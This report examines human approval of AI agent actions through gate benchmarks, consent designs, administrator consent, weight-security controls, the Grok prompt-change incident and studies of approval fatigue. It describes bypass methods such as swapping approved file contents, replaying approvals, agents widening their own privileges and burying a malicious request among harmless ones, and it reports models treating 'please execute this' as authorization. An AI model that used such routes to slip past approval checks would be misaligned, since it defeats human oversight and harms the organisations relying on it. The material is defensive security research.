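Facts can also change within fifteen minutes, so the system should check again just before it pays. A colleague might send the replacement at 10:10, or the employee might withdraw her consent. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment a service commits a change, because an agent may have seen an approval that no longer holds.

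A call's effect can change even when the call itself stays the same. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this problem stale consent. Suppose a reviewer approves a call to refund the customer's "latest order". The customer then buys a $1,500 television at 10:12, and at 10:15 the same call, with the same hash, refunds the television. The gate can prevent this by replacing "latest order" with the order number, O-9315, before it computes the hash or shows the approval screen. For less obvious cases, the paper proposes EffectGuard, a wrapper around the agent that test-runs risky actions to find out what they would do.

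*Guarded Commits* also considers what the approval depended on. GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, can tie an approval to a particular set of code changes, but not to an unchangeable copy of the evidence the reviewer saw or to the version of the policy in force. On the support desk, the evidence might be a photograph of the broken machine. If the customer could replace the photograph after the approval, nobody could later tell whether the employee had made a reasonable decision.

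The company has to choose which changes cancel an approval. If any change to the ticket canceled it, a customer who added "thank you" would send the refund back to the employee to approve again. Canceling only when something on a short list changes, such as the order's status or the total refunded so far, would avoid most of these repeat approvals.

Finally, the system logs the request, the screen, the answer and the result. It should log refusals too. Under the joint guidance, organisations should prioritise reviewing actions that people denied. A denied refund may be the first sign that somebody is testing the support desk. The log also needs testing under load. Jing's log lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Locking the file fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

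### A test of separated duties

Jing built and tested a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate can allow the action, deny it, or ask a person to decide. An approval applies only to the exact bytes of the file that will run, and it can be used only once.

The benchmark has 313 cases on a Windows computer: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the rules by expressing a forbidden action differently, 31 attempts to change an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system. The main measure is the share of bypass attempts that succeeded, excluding five that could never have run.

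| Version | Successful bypass attempts | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check of the file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system feature that limits which files a program can change, whatever command it uses. It accounts for about a quarter of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it was applied last, to the hardest cases, and stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that had got past everything else. A system with separation of duties but no sandbox would therefore be much less secure than the full result suggests.

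The file check raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3% among attacks that change or misuse approvals. It had no effect on bypass attempts, which it wasn't designed to stop. An early version compared only the action's description with the approval, so an attacker could get a file approved and then swap its contents. In a live test, two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none did. Making approvals single-use raised the share of blocked replays from 77.8% to 100%. Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

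The 7.7% comes from a software model of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the bypass commands against the real sandbox, in a relocated copy of the system. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of the 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close partly by luck, since the model had predicted none of those five. In a more direct test of 88 commands, 45 ran only when the sandbox was off.

The false denials look easy to reduce. The sandbox refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), mainly because the gate allowed the agent to write to a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. (Jing first measured 20.4%, then found that the sandbox model had misclassified five read-only tasks as attempts to write.) An administrator might prevent most of the six refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders, though Jing didn't test this.

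No human approver took part. Jing counted an action as executed whenever the gate asked for approval, assuming that an agent might grant its own request. The 7.7% is therefore the result with an approver who agrees to everything (*c* = 0 in the earlier formula for expected harm), and a person who refused some requests could only lower it. On the same assumption, the final version wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations. The paper's main results don't separate out those sent for approval, which a person would have had a chance to stop.

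### Telling the model to ask first

Instructing the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous, without a separate approval step, often failed in one test. Jing gave that instruction to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had each of them judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and 94.7% of the bypass attempts succeeded.

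These figures overstate how badly the instruction failed, because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on dangerous operations under this rule, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its answers. A model that asks for confirmation is following the instruction, and in a real deployment a person would then decide whether to approve the operation.

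These details still support putting the hold in the gate. GPT-6 Astra took the words "please execute this" as authorization, and anyone who can file a ticket can type them. The other two models often asked about harmless tasks, DeepSeek's in 62.7% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 28.0%. When a model judged the same case five times, its answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, so a customer's refund could need approval one day and not the next.

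### Designs for honest screens and safe signatures

Several designs from 2026 try to make approval trustworthy, but they protect against different failures.

| Design | Failure it addresses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Consent integrity | The agent misdescribes its own action | The agent can't get around the mediator or reach the approval screen |
| Verifiable action card | A web page or the agent misdescribes an action in the browser | The browser's own code and the computer are sound |
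| Threshold signing | An attacker controls one of several reviewers | The reviewers' keys stay out of the model's process |

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) takes the idea of consent integrity from digital signatures and hardware wallets. A hardware wallet is a small device that shows a payment on its own screen, so a compromised computer can't display one payment and get a signature for another. Weng applies the idea to coding agents, which run commands on a developer's machine. A mediator outside the agent intercepts each command and describes it to the user.

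Consent integrity has four conditions. The mediator must derive the description from the action itself. The description must include every fact that matters for security, such as whether data would leave the machine or files would be lost permanently. The user must see the description and answer through a channel where the agent can't display content or operate the controls. The consent must cover only that action.

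No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng settles for a weaker version of the second condition. The mediator must mark any command it can't explain as "uninspectable" and never present it as safe.

Weng's prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let the rest through without asking. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. Weng traces both results to the list of trusted programs. A longer list would reduce needless questions but let more misuse through.

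The 90.0% overstates the protection, because about two thirds of the flagged commands were only marked uninspectable and the user would have learned nothing about what they did. That label appeared on about 60% of the misuse commands and 87% of the normal ones, so it is useless as a warning. A user who saw it that often would have to approve nearly every command without reading it or stop using the agent.

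A support agent is a much easier case because a refund has only a handful of fields, and the company can look up every one in its own records. Weng's experiment is difficult because commands can do almost anything, which is a reason to give agents narrow tools where the work allows it. Jing's gate also accepts actions as typed requests with named fields, partly to avoid interpreting commands.

Weng built the parts that describe commands and bind approvals, but assumed the interception and the secure channel. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a complete version for agents that operate a browser. A web page can label a button "Continue" when the button submits a payment, and both the agent and a poorly designed approval screen might repeat that label. Their browser instead reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form it is about to submit.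 It shows them on a card, along with whether they came from the user's instruction or from the page. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and the default answer is no. When the user approves, the browser checks the action again before sending it, in case the page has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios with five open-weight models. No attacks succeeded when the card was used. Without it, the success rate ranged across models from 68% to 100% according to the paper's abstract, or from 80% to 100% according to its introduction. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card blocked no harmless action, so the remaining failures presumably came from the models' own mistakes.

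These tests used a scripted approver in place of the user. The 0% therefore means the card gave a perfectly attentive approver enough information to refuse every attack. Weng likewise leaves open whether people would understand an accurate description.

*Approve What, Exactly?* points out two further limits. Neither design has the approver sign the action, and the card appears on the same machine as the agent. An attacker who took over the whole computer, not just the model, could fake the user's answer. The paper proposes moving approval to a separate device and requiring a signature. For a company, this would mean combining a screen that accurately shows the action, like the card, with a passkey on the employee's phone.

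Threshold signing protects against a reviewer who is dishonest or whose account an attacker controls. The system splits a signing key into *n* shares and gives one to each reviewer. Any *t* reviewers can together produce a valid signature, but fewer can't. With *t* = 2 and *n* = 3, an attacker who controls one reviewer can't approve the $480 refund, and the company can still approve it when one reviewer is on holiday.

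*Approval Laundering* (2026) describes KITA, Zheng and Zhang's threshold-signing design for language-model agents. The key shares, like an agent's tokens, must stay outside the model's process. Threshold signing doesn't make the description on the approval screen more accurate, so if all the reviewers see the same false description, they may all sign in good faith.

The company could also collect separate signatures, as in Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026). The refund system would then check that enough different people with the right roles had signed the same action. This is simpler to set up, and the log records each approver. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by a language model, compares the two methods. Checking *r* separate signatures takes about *r* times as long as checking one. A threshold scheme can produce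 a single compact signature, but it needs a more complicated signing procedure.

According to the paper, most of the delay may come from waiting for people to respond. Under its proposal, a supervisor could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for a single mission, but each high-risk approval would still be tied to one robot, one version of the mission and an expiry time. In the same way, a support supervisor could approve all refunds up to $150 for one delayed shipment, for one day, but the coffee machine would still need its own approval.

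## Administrator consent for system changes and internal model data

The employee at the support desk can judge a $480 refund because it concerns one customer, whose ticket she has read. Suppose an attacker uses a ticket to tell the agent to change its own standing instructions so that refunds under $100 no longer need evidence. If the approval request goes to her, she may well agree, since the change would make her work easier. But it would apply to every ticket the company handles from then on, not only the ones she is responsible for.

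A request like this needs administrator consent, which is approval by someone responsible for the system rather than by the user who gave the task. Access to other customers' conversations also needs administrator consent, because the employee can't waive those customers' privacy for them. The employee may also have a personal interest in the decision. For example, if she could approve changes to her own refund limit, she would in effect have no limit.

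### Choosing the approver

The right approver depends on the asset, and on whether someone wants to change it or read it.

| Asset | Harm if changed | Harm if read | Suitable approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | The agent follows the new text on every ticket | Small, unless it contains passwords or confidential facts | The agent's owner, if someone else wrote the change |
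| Tool permissions | Any later injection can do more damage | An attacker learns which tools to aim for | A security administrator |
| Approval settings | Critical actions run without review | An attacker learns how to stay below the limits | Two administrators |
| Stored memory | One person's text affects work for others | Exposes facts about earlier users | The user for her own memory, the agent's owner for shared memory |
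| Training data | The model learns behaviour that is hard to find and remove | Exposes personal or confidential text | The data's owner and the head of the model team |
| Retrieval index | The agent repeats false documents | Exposes files to people who may not open the originals | The owner of the documents |
| Weights | Every user gets an altered model | A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards | Two people, one from outside the requester's team |
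| Conversation logs | Evidence of an attack disappears | Exposes other users' messages | Privacy or security staff |
| Keys | The company's own programs may stop working | The holder can act as the agent | A security administrator for changes; nobody should let a model read them |

A company that rents its model from a provider has no weights to guard, but it still has to protect most of the other assets.

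### A change from request to rollback

Suppose the support manager wants to raise the agent's refund limit from $100 to $150, because her staff spend hours approving refunds just above the old limit. She files a request that specifies the exact changes to the gate's rule and to the system prompt, which mentions the old limit. The agent may help her draft the wording, but it should have no credential that lets it apply the changes.

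Someone who didn't write the change then reviews it. If one in a hundred malicious tickets succeeds, as before, the higher limit raises the expected harm per malicious ticket from $1 to $1.50, which the reviewer can weigh against the hours saved. The reviewer also tests the new rule and prompt on old tickets, including some known attacks. If the agent drafted the wording, the reviewer should read it with the same caution as a ticket, since a stranger's text may have influenced it.

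Once the reviewer approves a change, an engineer gets thirty minutes' access to the live system. The deployment software installs only the approved version and applies it to a small share of tickets at first. It logs the old and new versions, and who requested, approved and installed the change.

If refunds suddenly jump, an employee on call restores the old version of the prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to "known-good" behaviour. Restoring a prompt is quick, but it doesn't recover money already paid or remove notes that the agent saved while following the bad instructions. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because deleting an example from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The company has to go back to older weights or train again.

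### The changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for prompt changes in 2025, and someone got around it. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies to users on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's account, in which someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at 3:15 one morning in May. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then told users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something unrelated, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

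The incident did not involve prompt injection. xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and that its code review process had been "circumvented", but it did not explain how or say what happened to the staff responsible. It restored the earlier prompt. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that when Grok later expressed doubt about how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust, xAI blamed the same modification.

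This was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI blamed the earlier unauthorized change, in February, on a former OpenAI employee. Blaming an individual doesn't explain why one person could change the live prompt.

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes, and add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. IT-Online reports that the company also said it would have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

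Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but they may see it only after it has taken effect. They also have to trust that the published text is the one in use. The monitoring team can shorten an incident but not prevent it. The extra checks could prevent one, but xAI didn't specify them, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks block the method the employee used.

RAND, a US research organisation, had described this kind of weakness a year earlier in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report says that when sensitive code needs several people's approval, nobody should be able to bypass them, and it lists ways people do, such as using a "force submit" feature, editing the files directly instead of through the usual tools, or exploiting a software flaw. The safest arrangement for a prompt is a live system that rejects any version without a valid approval, whoever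 installs it.

### Keeping agents away from their own settings

An agent that can write to its live prompt could cause the same kind of incident after reading a single malicious message. The rule that an agent must never change its own privileges therefore has to cover its prompt, its approval settings, and any indirect route to them. An agent can change its own limits if it can create an account with wider permissions, add a name to the list of approvers, or edit the code that contains the gate's rules. This is a particular problem for coding agents because their job is to edit files. The company can keep the settings outside any folder the agent can write to and let it submit proposed changes for review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want to stop agents from passing authority to other agents without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record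 of who granted what.

Permissions can become too broad even if no agent changes them. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains enough access to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend logging every change of identity or privilege and auditing the log regularly.

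### Administrator consent in Microsoft Entra

Many companies already use administrator consent when an employee wants to connect an outside program to their data. Microsoft Entra manages logins and permissions for organisations, including those that use Microsoft's email and office software. In late 2025, its default policy began to require an administrator's consent before outside apps could access email and Teams content (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). Under this policy, an employee who wants another company's AI assistant to read her email needs an administrator to approve it first. Microsoft scheduled the requirement to cover more email permissions from June 2026.

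If the company has turned on the request workflow, the employee can ask for approval from the consent screen. Microsoft's *Admin consent workflow overview* explains that her request joins a queue for an administrator or designated reviewer, and that she gets an email once someone has acted on it. The company sets how many days a request stays open. If nobody decides in that time, the request expires, according to Mondoo's settings listing, *microsoft.adminConsentRequestPolicy*.

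Under Microsoft's *Configure admin consent workflow*, naming someone as a reviewer gives them no new permissions, so they can grant a particular consent only if they already have the permissions it requires. Otherwise, anyone who could edit the list of reviewers could create an approver. Microsoft's *Review admin consent requests* adds that reviewers can see every request but can act only on those made after they became reviewers. An attacker who got onto the list therefore couldn't approve a request that was already pending, though an accomplice could resubmit it.

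The workflow controls which programs get access but doesn't check what they do with it. An administrator's consent may cover the whole organisation, so administrators should consider both whether a program's maker is honest and what an injection could make the program do.

Microsoft's *Configure user consent* says that changes to consent settings affect only future consents. A company that tightened its policy this year may still have assistants reading mailboxes because an employee clicked "accept" years ago, and it has to find and remove those old consents separately.

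### Two people for model weights

One reviewer can decide a request for administrator consent in Microsoft Entra, but some developers require two people to approve access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it or cut off access.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party control over access to model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must authorize the request when it is made. Access ends automatically after a limited time. In its published roadmap for 2026, Anthropic says its protections will stay at least as rigorous.

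The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects weights, and assigns particular teams to the most critical parts. To save time, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Code can contain text aimed at the model reviewing it, so a person should still decide on any change to the access controls.

RAND sets out five security levels as benchmarks, not as a formal standard. The third, meant to withstand organised criminals and insiders, requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies, and no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights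 through an interface that limits how much data comes out.

These caps matter because two-person approval gets weaker as the number of eligible people grows. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given employee's account in a year, these chances are independent, and any two eligible employees can authorize access together.

| Eligible employees | Chance of controlling at least one | Chance of controlling at least two |
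|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

With 100 eligible employees, the second approver would add little protection against this attacker. The true risk could be higher, because one convincing email can fool two colleagues, so their chances of being fooled aren't independent. The company can reduce the risk by letting only a few people act as the second approver.

RAND also suggests controls that don't depend on anyone's judgment. For example, a developer could limit each researcher to taking 1 gigabyte a month out of the system that holds the weights. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need about eight years, and ten working together would need about ten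 months. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind on outgoing data.

These controls work because a developer can keep weights on a small number of servers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to research ideas, which are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and which a person can repeat at a conference without permission to open a file. They recommend dividing up the knowledge so that fewer people have all of it, and they expect strict protection to disrupt daily work more than it does for weights.

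In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading laboratories are finishing RAND's second level and moving into the third, but notes that nobody states this publicly.

### Insiders and hijacked agents

A dishonest employee and a hijacked agent can both misuse legitimate access, but the same control may work well against one and poorly against the other.

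| Control | Dishonest employee | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Little help, because she has one | Stops the agent unless a person uses the key for it |
| Second approver | Stops her if she acts alone | Stops the agent if the approver can see what the request would do |
| Fewer permissions for the agent | No help if she has her own access | Limits the damage |
| Staff vetting | Some help | No help |
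| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |

An agent compromised by prompt injection may have its best chance of gaining access through an honest employee. Suppose an engineer's coding agent reads a poisoned web page and drafts a request for access to model weights, supposedly to investigate a failed training run. The engineer touches her security key out of habit to confirm the request, and her colleague approves it because he knows her. The approval screen should show that an agent wrote the request, and he should check the reason with her before approving it.

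A spy can use an employee in much the same way. RAND points out that a spy doesn't have to reveal who he works for and can invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs, so she may think she is exposing wrongdoing. A second approver helps here too, provided he hasn't heard the same story.

Anthropic's standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" ones, who have lasting access or can request temporary access. It therefore doesn't guarantee protection against dishonesty by the employees who go through two-party control, though the control still makes it harder for one of them to steal weights alone. According to Anthropic's record of its policy changes, the exclusion was narrower before May 2025 and explicitly applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's third level, by contrast, treats insiders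 as a central threat.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes that the company meets even its own standard. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic publishes only a summary of many of its controls.

By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This system would also need protection, because it would read text written by the people and models it monitors.

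### Emergencies, delay and the power of administrators

Some problems can't wait until an administrator is available. If the support agent starts paying refunds to strangers overnight, the employee on call should be able to switch it off or restore an already reviewed version without asking anybody. Giving the agent more access can usually wait until morning, so it should still need the normal approvals.

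Occasionally someone needs wider access immediately, for example to repair a system when the approval software has failed. Companies keep "break glass" accounts for these emergencies. RAND is particularly worried about them because they bypass many other defences, and because the holders can include legal or administrative staff, who may be easier to trick than engineers. The company can keep the credential on a physical key that is locked away, alert several people whenever anyone uses it, have the access expire within an hour, and review every use the next day. An agent should never be able to declare an emergency, because an attacker can describe any request as urgent.

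In ordinary cases the main drawback is delay. Under RAND's third level, security staff must review a sensitive action before anyone can carry it out, and RAND warns that the wait may be significant. The employee who wanted help with her email may give up or paste the messages into a personal chatbot account, where her company has no control over them. A list of programs that administrators have already approved would give her a faster and safer choice.

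Administrator consent also gives a few people great power. Microsoft recommends keeping its highly privileged Global Administrator role for emergencies and for cases where no lesser role will do. In March 2026 it began letting a narrower role, the AI Administrator, approve apps and agents for a whole organisation. Application permissions let a program act without a signed-in user. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, the AI Administrator cannot approve them for Microsoft Graph, the interface to much of an organisation's data. With this change, fewer people need the Global Administrator role for routine work, but more people can approve agents.

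An administrator who can approve requests and choose the approvers can approve anything, and so can anyone who steals his login. The company should stop him from approving his own requests, require a second person for changes to the list of approvers, and keep the log where he can't edit it. A small firm with only one administrator can't do all of this. It could instead delay each change to permissions by a day and notify the owner immediately, so she has time to cancel any she doesn't recognise.

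## How often people catch dangerous requests

Jing's tests assumed an approver who agrees to everything, while Irshad and colleagues assumed one who never makes a mistake. Real people fall somewhere in between, and the value of an approval step depends on how often they catch dangerous requests. In the largest experiment so far, people behaved much more like Jing's approver.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

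Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most such actions. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default on most of its subscription plans to an automatic reviewer, a separate model that judges tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this reviewer with people.

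A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, telling them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

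The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

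In the earlier formula for expected harm, a catch rate of 13.6% leaves about 86% of the harm. If the support agent could refund up to $5,000 and an employee had to approve each refund, that review would cut the expected loss per malicious ticket from $50 to about $43. Capping refunds at $100 instead would cut it to $1.

About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so tiredness can't be the main problem. If a company's reviewers behaved like these testers, their approval would be a weak control even when they weren't tired.

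### How far the result carries over

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as people do at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose database is at stake would presumably look harder. But they knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make it look routine.

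The testers' background also matters, because people can't judge a shell command they can't read. Anthropic describes the testers as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the result whether everyone catches about one in seven, or whether one person in seven catches nearly every one and the rest catch none. The difference matters to an employer, who in the second case could find the careful people and give them the job.

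Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, the late group would contain more careless people, which would account for part of the fall.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain a change that makes the product less annoying to use, so an independent replication would be very useful. But only an enormous bias could produce a 75-point gap, so the automatic reviewer is probably better than a typical user at catching obviously dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is much less reliable for predicting how an employee would handle a refund.

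### Approval rates and attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate says very little about that. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

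approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the user refuses 3% of the harmless ones because they aren't what she wanted. Her overall approval rate is nearly the same whether she catches every dangerous request (96.9%) or none of them (97.0%). Measuring *c* requires a known number of dangerous requests, so the experiment is far better evidence than the usage figures.

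Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people will push back when they object to what an agent proposes. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous requests either.

People can't catch dangerous requests they never see, and many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is nearly as permissive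 as having no prompts.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

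Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval because mistakes there can do a lot of damage, and her sessions would then contain more serious harm regardless of which reviewer was better.

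The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging rate may differ between the modes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety systems flagged one in a thousand manual sessions and three in a thousand automatic ones. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, making the automatic mode's rate the higher of the two instead of the lower. Without the real flagging rates, nobody can say which mode had more harm per session.

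### Studies by other researchers

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, but the review found very little research on the users making those decisions. The paper calls for such research but does not include a user study.

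The closest thing to an independent check on Anthropic's figure is an experiment with 113 Americans who don't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

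That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and several differences could explain it. Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. They should have refused more than a third of the requests, so they were constantly reminded that the assistant could overstep. There were also only 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue.

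Some of the unwanted actions were also not dangerous. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Surveys of developers add what people say about their own habits. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests and could choose more than one description of how they handle them:

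| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |

The last row is another reason not to equate a high approval rate with inattention. A developer may approve a hundred requests to read files and still stop at the one to delete something. But these are self-reports, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

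In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside tools. An injection that steals data usually needs both kinds of access.

Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after adjusting for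 how often and how long people had used agents. Sending staff a list of past attacks therefore probably won't fix careless approval.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

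Wang and colleagues write that most people ignored early browser warnings about insecure connections. They add that researchers improved people's responses by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic. Studies of Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. An agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone app's, because an app requests permissions from a short, fixed list, such as camera access, while an agent can write a new command each time. The user has to work out what the command does and whether the task needs it.

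*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied real work on GitHub, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

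Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This inference is weak because better code would also get fewer comments, and they did not directly measure whether the code improved. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first *C* requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%:

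reliability after *n* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)), for *n* > *C*

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous requests by the fiftieth request. Asking the reviewer about every action in a set of 125 let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some dangerous actions ran without review.

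An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. In the simulation, after 50 harmless actions, the attacker had a 40% chance of success when the system requested approval for most routine actions, and no chance when it requested approval for a quarter of them. On the support desk, the attacker could file 50 ordinary complaints that each need a refund slightly above the limit, then file the malicious one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, and that Anthropic and Perplexity both call this fatigue a core vulnerability.

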